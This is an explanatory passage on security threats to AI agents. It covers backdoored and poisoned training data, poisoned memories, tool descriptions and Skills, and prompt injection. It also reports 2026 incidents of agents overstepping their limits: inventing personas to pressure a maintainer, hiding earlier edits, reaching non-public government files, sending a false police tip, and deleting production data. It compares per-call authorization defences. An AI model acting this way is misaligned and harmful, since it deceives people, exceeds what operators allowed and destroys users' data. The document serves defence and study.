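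In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger arrives in a tool result, such as the contents of a file. The payload can wipe the user's project or install malicious software while the agent carries on with its task. Syros and colleagues reached success rates of up to 96.2%. Because the payload is a valid tool call in a standard format, the backdoor can work in several harnesses. Poisoning initially made the models worse at coding, but brief reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss, and some poisoned models outperformed the clean originals. The attack barely worked unless the training examples included written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger, so a defender who can read the model's reasoning may be able to notice the attack.

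In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used ordinary topic words as triggers, such as the name of a dementia drug in a medical assistant. When a trigger comes up, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker inside what appears to be a search request. The attacker's server can return text that leads the agent to ask for more personal details. A log would show a memory lookup and a search, both of which the agent is supposed to perform.

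### When clean data strengthens the poison

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. None learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the training data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models often made the malicious call even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to discover.

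In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned data had little effect until someone added clean data. In one experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can acquire a trait by training on output from a copy of itself, even when the output doesn't show that trait.

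A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with a prompt to do whatever passed the grading script. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary prompt stayed close to its original level.

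Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a number sequence always occurs together with the name Michael, so the data don't reveal which of them goes with German. Training tends to attribute the German to the task, because that requires a smaller change to the model. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as:

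*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

Here *L* is the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present, *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* is the number of clean ones. *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. These figures are close to the measured rates of 0% and 72%, but they are weak support for the explanation because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The formula also doesn't explain why a second model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

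The effect depends on the kind of clean data. In the German experiment, it disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. The language models were small, and the researchers did not test pretraining. Their results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who always mixed poisoned and clean data in training and so did not measure the effect of poisoned data alone.

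A company could test a supplier's dataset in isolation, find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor when it combines the dataset with its own clean examples. Similarly, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety check and still make a model misaligned.

### Retrieval stores, memories and tool descriptions

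Security researchers also use "poisoning" for tampering with text that an agent stores or loads repeatedly. This tampering doesn't change the model's weights, but it outlasts a single task.

| What the attacker tampers with | How long the change lasts | How it affects the model | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | As long as the model is in use | Through its weights | Everyone who uses the model |
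| Document in a retrieval store | Until someone removes it | As text, when a search returns it | Anyone whose request retrieves it |
| Long-term memory entry | Until someone removes it | As text, in later sessions | Usually the user whose memory it is |
| Tool description | Until someone corrects it | As text, whenever the harness supplies it | Anyone whose agent loads the tool |

A retrieval store is a collection of documents that software searches for passages relevant to a request. If an attacker adds a false returns guide to the shop's store, it could influence every refund conversation in which the software retrieves it. Like data poisoning, this attack can persist and affect many conversations, but it works like an injection. Zhang and Pei group it with indirect injection because, at run time, the hostile content steers a model whose training was not tampered with.

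Long-term memory lets an agent keep information between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, models them as indirect injections that the agent saves and later retrieves. A saved entry can lie dormant like a backdoor, but it still acts as text once the agent reads it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents retrieve memories without verifying their origin, and that existing injection defences give incomplete coverage.

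Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories about users through documents and web pages. The attack added a memory up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that a rate like this, which counts only cases where the memory was retrieved, is not the success rate of the whole attack. The agent must store the memory, retrieve it and act on it, so the overall rate is the product of the probabilities of those three steps.

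Syros and colleagues explain that the harness includes the tools' descriptions in the text the model receives at each step. An attacker who controls the description of `issue_refund` could add a sentence directing refunds to another card, and the agent would read it before every decision, including decisions about other tools. This is also injection, but the hostile text comes with the software instead of in a customer's message.

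A related demonstration used a Skill, a package of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the security company Mitiga Labs published one in a public catalogue in February 2026, presented it as a testing utility and inflated its download count. Once a developer activated it, the Skill sent the project's entire code to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

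### Detection and repair

People can read stored text, compare it with earlier versions and delete it. Deleting the false returns guide stops it from affecting future searches, because the model's weights never changed. But an agent can still keep a memory derived from the guide, and deleting both does not recover refunds already paid.

People can't find a backdoor simply by reading a model's weights, and Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure can certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Ordinary testing helps little because it is unlikely to include the trigger. For example, the larger of Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models matched the original model's average score across 18 benchmarks.

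Filtering the training data is also difficult. Hu and colleagues' poisoned text reads like ordinary technical prose and makes up a tiny share of the corpus, so a filter would need to catch almost all of the poison.

Pallakonda and colleagues did find three methods that exposed their backdoor. One samples the model's output with unusually high randomness, which can make the payload appear without its trigger. Another compares the model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, which is realistic for organisations that host models but not for most users. The third checks each tool call before it runs and needs no access to the weights. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the test doesn't establish how well the check would catch other payloads. Such a check can also stop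 calls caused by prompt injection, because both attacks lead to a proposed tool call, as Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. It gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three stages of clean training in the largest model. BadAgent's attack success rate generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

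Replacing the weights is safer. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, as in the shop's case, the developer can return to the original model and fine-tune it again without the altered conversations. If it entered during pretraining, the developer must find and remove the poisoned documents and repeat the pretraining, or switch to a different model.

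## Unauthorised actions without an attacker, and the threats compared

An agent can take an unauthorised action even when nobody has planted hostile text or tampered with its training data. It may make a mistake, or it may pursue its goal by means that the person who set the goal would have refused. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the second "genie behavior". Several incidents in 2026 show both.

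### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested seven models on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, known as a flag, inside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

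Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people files and messages meant to make them run malicious software. It left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to find, which was attempted prompt injection by an agent with no attacker behind it.

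AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July.

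AISI attributes the actions mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Outside text played a part in a few runs, though it came from another agent under test rather than an outside attacker. That agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

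Researchers still disagree about whether the model believed it was acting in the real world. AISI's first report called the evidence "a mixed picture". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A sincere mistake about the setting therefore can't explain all of the behaviour. Models from other developers showed similar results.

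Anthropic found something compatible when it analysed a separate group of incidents from its own cyber evaluations. Its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The models in those incidents kept to the exercises they had been set, which suggests that they pursued the task too far rather than pursuing a separate aim.

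AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases that depended on people being alert. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, but AISI's figures are a poor estimate of how often deployed agents misbehave, because the test was deliberately permissive and required the model to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

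### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Other agents overstepped while doing much more ordinary work. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

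OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The agent had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It did not have permission to read the non-public files, but a vulnerability in the portal made them accessible.

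The dispute is mostly about the response. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the agent's activity at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next day. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and called the situation "unacceptable". Albanese also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

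On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a wider review of its models' behaviour. It groups the cases into four categories, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, which makes most of the cases hard for outsiders to assess.

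The Philadelphia police have confirmed one such incident. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent an invented tip through the police form there. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions, as Anthropic reported them, barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

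The tip was marked as spam and not passed to investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases it found as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Both can be true because a spam filter on the receiving end, rather than Anthropic's own controls, limited the damage. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

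### Deleted data

Agents can also do serious damage inside the systems of the people they work for. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that three months of customer data disappeared. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus in Cursor, a programming tool. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, it was doing a routine task when it found a credential in the company's code that gave it access to the database, and it deleted the backups too.

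Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the credential was genuine and allowed it. Jer Crane, the company's founder, blamed Cursor and Claude, while many people who read Crane's account online blamed Crane. That account is the main source for the story, and the type of credential is unconfirmed.

The cause is clearer in a case from September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repair software for analysing stock options. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It completed ten repairs without trouble. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old environment, the agent followed these pointers without recognising what they were.

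The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 belonged to the working environment. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this took just over 100 seconds. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The deletion also removed the stored history the developer needed to restore the files. Other developers blamed poor backup practice. This account, too, comes from the person affected, in a Reddit post that is no longer available.

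### Available capability and intended authority

An agent's available capability is everything its tools, credentials and network access let it do. Its intended authority is what the person or organisation behind the task meant it to do. Bhushan (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the AISI incident happened because the agent's available capability was broader than its intended authority. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its guide for security teams, where it warns that a tool connection "is not permission to use every capability it exposes".

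Written rules lie somewhere between the two, and they can fail because nothing enforces them or because they are incomplete. The developer who lost 48,218 files had stated the right rule, but the agent was still able to delete the originals. A check outside the model could have enforced that rule. In the Philadelphia case, even software that enforced Anthropic's list of prohibitions exactly might have let the false tip through, since the list did not mention forms and a tip is not obviously destructive.

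Bhushan also separates *authority failures*, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task, from *containment failures*, in which it defeats security controls to gain more access. The Medicare case does not fit neatly into either group, because the agent used internet access that OpenAI had given it but reached files that another organisation had not meant to expose. OpenAI could not have repaired every weak website in advance, but it could have limited which sites the agent could contact or what it could send to them.

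Limiting what agents can do to what they are authorised to do can make their intended work harder. AISI gave its agents internet access for a legitimate purpose and wanted the test to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

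### One refund, four causes

In the refund example, suppose the agent calls `issue_refund` for order 4417 and $180, but gives a stranger's card as the destination. At least four causes could produce this call.

| Cause | What leads to the call | Where the cause would show | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A delivery note posing as a shop rule names the stranger's card | In the text the agent read | Remove the note and limit what customers' text can influence |
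| Backdoor | A harmless phrase in the note triggers behaviour learned from altered training examples | In repeated tests with and without the phrase | Replace the model's weights |
| Model error | The agent is handling two refunds and copies the card from the wrong one | In the other customer's record | Have ordinary software fill in the destination |
| Over-eager pursuit | The card on file has expired, so the agent looks for any other card that will accept the money | In the steps after the first refund failed | Make the agent stop and ask when a refund fails |

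Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check on the call does not need to know which cause was at work, a property the paper calls "compromise-source independence". The paper's control, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. For a payment, it compares the proposed destination with a list of verified accounts that the operator maintains. The shop's equivalent would be the card recorded for the order. The decision *d* is a function of three inputs:

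*d* = *D*(*c*, *Γ*, *P*)

Here *c* is the proposed call, *Γ* is trusted context supplied by the application, and *P* is the operator's policy. The cause of the call is not an input, so *D* must give the same answer whenever these three are the same. Mellafe Zuvic makes this claim only for injection and compromised models, but the same reasoning applies to errors and over-eager pursuit.

The evidence for this is mostly ScopeGate's design. In one test, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a malicious payout call by hand. A widely used agent framework ran it by default, and ScopeGate denied it. In another, an injection disguised as a routine finance update led two models to attempt an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied those calls too. None of the tests used a backdoored model, but this matters little because the check is a fixed function whose decision can't depend on where a call came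 from. The harder practical question is whether every call passes through the check.

Source independence also requires that the model be unable to influence the policy. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from the model's output, even indirectly. If the shop's agent could edit the customer's stored card details, the list of verified destinations would no longer be independent of the agent, and the check would lose its value against all four causes.

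Some checks deliberately give up source independence. Errico's specification, for example, also uses the session context. The injected refund and the mistaken one could then get different results, because their sessions look different. Such a check could catch calls whose parameters look normal, but its result would depend on judging the session as well as comparing values.

The main benefit for the shop is being able to stop the payment without solving the problems behind it. Backdoors are hard to detect, and a copying error contains no hostile text for a filter to find. The same principle applies to containment in general. After its investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". In its guide, OpenAI likewise asks for controls that keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

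### What the check leaves unexplained

In all four cases, the shop's log would contain the same entry, recording that the destination was not on the verified list. If the shop assumed an injection and deleted the delivery note, but the model was backdoored, it would make the same call the next time the phrase appeared. If the shop replaced the model when the cause was a customer's note, the next model might follow the note too. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges this limit under the heading "Containment is not cure". ScopeGate does not detect poisoned weights, repair a model, or control the text the model sends to users.

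The four causes can also lead to different behaviour after a denial. An agent that copied the wrong card may correct itself when it receives the error. An over-eager agent may look for another way to do the task. OpenAI's agent moved on to the Medicare portal after its first target had refused it, and the agent in AISI's test kept looking for new routes when others failed. A backdoored model could disclose private data in its reply, which a check on tool calls would not stop. The check is therefore source-independent for a single call but not for the rest of the session. Repeated denials give an operator a reason to stop the agent and investigate.

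Fixing what went wrong in the July incidents depended on that kind of investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses AISI's incident and three others in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It attributes them to a failure of operational security and two problems in the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Tighter network controls address the security failure but leave the model's tendencies in place. Further training might reduce those tendencies, but it would not close an open network connection.

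The diagnosis was difficult even with full transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rebuild the test and question the model about its scope, and they warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. An organisation that recorded only tool calls and denials would have much less evidence. To distinguish the four causes of the refund, the shop would also need the text the agent had read, the exact version of the model, and the steps before the call.

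### The three threat models compared

The three threat models overlap, since a bad refund always involves a tool call and can also involve a hostile note or a poisoned model. The action-layer model covers the widest range of causes, including those behind the 2026 incidents, which filters for hostile text and clean training sets are not designed to prevent. But it covers only harm done through a tool call, and it depends on rules that match what people intended.

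| | Action layer | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | The money, records and systems that the agent's tools can reach | The user's and operator's control over the agent while it reads outside content | The behaviour the model learns in training |
| Who or what causes the harm | Anyone or anything that leads to an unauthorised call, including the agent's own error | Someone who can put text where the agent will read it | Someone who can alter training data or publish a tampered model |
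| When | When a tool call is about to run | During a task, when the agent reads the text | Before deployment, with effects whenever the trigger appears |
| Where it can be seen | In the proposed call, the authorization decision and the record of the effect | In the text the agent read and the steps that followed | In the training data, in comparisons with a clean model, or in behaviour after a trigger |
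| What fixes it | Narrower permissions, checks on each call, and approval for serious actions | Removing the text, training models to resist it, and limiting what it can influence | Removing the poisoned data and replacing the weights |
| What it misses | The cause of the call, harm in ordinary replies, and harmful calls that the rules allow | Errors, over-eager actions, and backdoors with harmless-looking triggers | Hostile text read by a clean model, errors, and over-eager actions |

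## Which tool, and with which parameters

Software can check a tool call in three ways before it runs:

- *Capability gating* decides in advance which tools an agent can see or use.
- *Schema validation* checks that the parameters have the right names and types.
- *Per-call authorization* decides whether the agent may use these particular values in this context.

Take again the $180 refund for order 4417, with a stranger's card as the destination and everything else correct.

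| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | Does this agent have `issue_refund`? | Pass |
| Schema validation | Is the amount a number, and is the destination text? | Pass |
| Per-call authorization | May the refund for order 4417 go to this card? | Fail |

A stricter schema would sometimes be enough. The shop could make `card_on_file` the only destination the schema accepts, or remove the destination parameter and have the payment software look up the card. Either change works because each order has one correct destination. But the same schema applies to every call, so it can't set a limit that depends on the order, such as the price the customer paid.

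### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that supply the harness and the code for running tools. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. The audit examined whether each one, by default, compares a call's actual values with a policy before running the tool, and refuses the call if the comparison fails. All three provided capability gating, but none provided this check.

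LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but its return value can't block the call. LlamaIndex also checks that the tool exists and then passes it the model's parameters. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and does not treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the access key's permissions, but forwards the amount, customer and other payment details as the model supplied them.

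Mellafe Zuvic does not call these gaps vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave authorization to the developer. The audit also excluded Stripe's remote server, which may apply its own checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran the LangGraph framework with a scripted agent and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, all three would carry out a hijacked agent's calls to tools outside its task. Both work for VotalAI, which sells authorization software, but anyone can check their finding against the frameworks' public code.

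Capability gating, which limits the tools an agent has, is still useful. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked agents to summarise a project report and gave them an unnecessary tool for reading a secret file. Hostile instructions led agents to call tools without authorization. In the protected versions, capability gating was one of the controls that prevented specific violations.

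Developers can add per-call checks themselves. LangChain documents an optional component that checks each tool call against a configurable policy and can pause for a person to decide. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes similar checks on a tool's arguments. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends running a fixed check outside the model before every call and denying any call that no rule permits.

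AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of such a rule for refunds. It is meant to let only a user named John process refunds, up to and including $500. The condition reads:

```
principal.getTag("username") == "John" && context.input.amount < 500
```

This does authorize individual values, but the rule is mistaken, and a fixed check enforces a mistaken rule consistently. It would refuse every refund of exactly $500, which the stated requirement allows.

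### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

The missing check matters only if models make calls that it would have stopped. Mellafe Zuvic reports results for 27 models on a companion benchmark, in which each injection presented a dangerous action as a step needed to finish the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

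These rates measure attempts rather than breaches, because the test software used fake data and blocked real transfers. The averages have no confidence intervals, and some flagship models had high rates, so price is an unreliable guide to any one model's rate. Developers have released newer models since June. Mellafe Zuvic classed models as cheaper based on their suitability for high-volume work, without evidence of which models companies use.

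The wording of the injection had a large effect. In separate paired tests, GLM-4.7 attempted the unauthorised action 28.3% of the time after a crude instruction and 100% when the same action appeared to be part of the task. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from zero to 57.1%. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%, which could reflect real resistance or difficulty with the test's format.

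### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's program ScopeGate runs outside the model and checks its calls in five stages. In the following example, the shop has set a $200 ceiling and listed the card for order 4417 as the only permitted destination.

| Stage | Requirement | Refund to the card on file | Refund to a stranger's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | Pass | Pass |
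| Authorization | Each restricted parameter has a permitted value | Pass | Denied |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling | Pass | Not reached |
| Idempotency | The application has supplied a key for this operation | Pass | Not reached |
| Default deny | The call has passed every other stage without an error | Allowed | Not reached |

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate only checks that the key is present, so the payment service still has to recognise the repeat.

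An early prototype of ScopeGate used a simple test for amounts above the ceiling, which let NaN through. NaN ("not a number") is a special value computers use for undefined results, and testing whether it is greater than any number returns false. The money stage now requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

The shop would need to make two additions to the published algorithm. The algorithm returns only "allow" or "deny", so it can't request the approval that version 12 of the refund policy requires for refunds above $100. It also checks each parameter against a separate list, so an agent handling refunds for two customers whose cards are both on the list could send one customer's money to the other. To prevent this, the shop would need a rule that links each card to its order.

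In the tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks, which included altered tool names, invisible characters and parameters of the wrong type. A second test gave another model, GLM-5.2, the reason for each denial and let it try again for 40 rounds. ScopeGate denied all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts and allowed both of its legitimate calls. The other nine attempts were malformed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten calls in a separate test of legitimate requests.

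The evidence is narrow. The same author wrote the defence and the collection of attacks, and all the payments were mocked. Mellafe Zuvic calls for testing by others, longer adaptive attacks and attempts to tamper with the policy. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks useful work. If they were a random sample, ten successes would be compatible with ScopeGate wrongly blocking up to about 26% of legitimate calls.

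### When nobody can list the permitted values

A list of permitted values, or allowlist, suits refunds because the shop already knows which card belongs to each order. It works badly when the correct value is unknown until the agent finds it. For example, a user may ask an assistant to pay an electricity bill when the supplier's account number appears only on the bill. A fixed list would block the payment, but a rule that accepted any account would also accept an attacker's. Email recipients and web addresses raise the same problem.

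*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that require agents to change plans as they find new information. When every sensitive value had to appear in the user's request, an agent running GPT-4o mini completed 18.3% of tasks when not under attack. When the agent could use any value it had encountered, it completed 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded.

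### ROPE: checking where a value came from

ROPE tries to avoid this trade-off by checking a value's provenance. It trusts three origins:

- the user's request and verified identity
- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from Alice's verified address
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as order numbers generated by the platform

The process has four steps:

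1. Before any task begins, the developer lists the tools that change something or send data out, along with their sensitive parameters. Each parameter gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request and adjusts those rules. It never reads the web pages, emails or other content that the agent retrieves.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels each piece of content by origin, using information from the platform.
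4. Before a state-changing call runs, ordinary software checks that each sensitive value satisfies its rule.

For a rule *m* based on origin, the permitted values at step *t* are:

Adm*ₜ*(*m*) = {*v* : *v* occurs whole in some *c* ∈ *C*ₜ(*a*), with *a* ∈ *A*(*m*)}

*A*(*m*) is the set of origins that the rule accepts, and *C*ₜ(*a*) is the text the agent has received from origin *a* so far. The word "whole" rules out partial matches, so a trusted email that mentions `notevil.com` doesn't allow the agent to use `evil.com`. The set of accepted text can grow during the task, but the rules stay the same.

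In the benchmark, the default rule for refunds requires the order number to come from the request or the user's records. The shop could apply the same rule to the refund's destination. ROPE would then accept a card from the order's protected payment field and reject one that appeared only in the delivery note, because the customer wrote the note. Rewording the note would make no difference. Ma and colleagues prove this property assuming that the platform's origin labels are accurate.

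However, if the agent had read two customers' orders, both cards could count as trusted, so an origin check alone would not stop the agent from choosing the wrong one.

The following results are for GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added protection | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Progent | Generates rules for tool calls from the request | 6.7% | 14.6% |
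| PFI | Hides untrusted content from the planning model | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| DRIFT | Compares the agent's actions with an expected plan | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | Checks the origin of sensitive values | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Across four agent models, ROPE kept attack success at 0.2% to 0.3%, and the agents still completed 59% to 84% of the tasks they had completed without a defence. Attacks that adapted to ROPE did little better. Many of the tasks that failed under ROPE also failed without it. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

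The results depend on the router, which in the main tests was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agents it protected. With cheaper routers, task completion fell to 20.0–23.3% and attack success rose to 1.6–5.8%. A safeguard that stopped routers from loosening the default rules reduced attack success to zero with every router, but the cheaper ones then completed only 15.0–18.3% of tasks.

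Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded across AgentDyn and an older benchmark, AgentDojo. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE does not check. Another 21 attacks sent harmful content to a permitted destination. In one of these, a user asked the agent to send Alice an article summary, and the agent also sent her a phishing link. Alice was a permitted recipient, and the message body could contain any text. In the remaining seven of the 51 attacks, the user had left a sensitive value to be determined entirely by content that an attacker could edit.

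ROPE also refused the electricity payment. The supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have changed it, so ROPE had no trusted text to check it against. The refusal was safe but left the bill unpaid.

### ToolFence: turning a request into permitted calls

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) focus on what they call within-tool hijacking, in which an attacker changes a sensitive parameter but not the choice of tool, as with the altered refund. In their system, a language model first turns the user's request into a set of permitted calls, each with limits on its values and number of uses. This model sees the request and the reviewed tool descriptions, but no outside content.

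For Dana's request, the permission might be:

- Tool: `issue_refund`
- Order: 4417, as stated in the request
- Amount: $180, as stated in the request
- Destination: the card field returned by the order lookup
- Uses: one

A program that uses no language model then checks each proposed call. It allows a call *c* under permission *γ* when:

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ *κ* > 0

A permission allows a tool call only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the permission, the parameter values meet its restrictions, and the permission has uses left (*κ* is the number remaining). A refund to a stranger's card fails because the card doesn't meet the restrictions, and a second refund fails because the permission has no uses left. Retrieved text can supply a value that the permission calls for, but it can't create a new permission.

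Sometimes the compiled set omits a call that the task needs. When the agent proposes such a call, ToolFence has a separate language model review it. The reviewer receives the user's request, the tool, and where each parameter's value must come from, but not the values in the proposed call. If the reviewer approves, ToolFence adds the permission and the agent must propose the call again. This adds flexibility but somewhat reduces certainty, because a model's judgement can now expand what the agent may do.

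ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero on AgentDojo. Task completion without an attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a timed subset, tasks took 1.63 times as long as without a defence.

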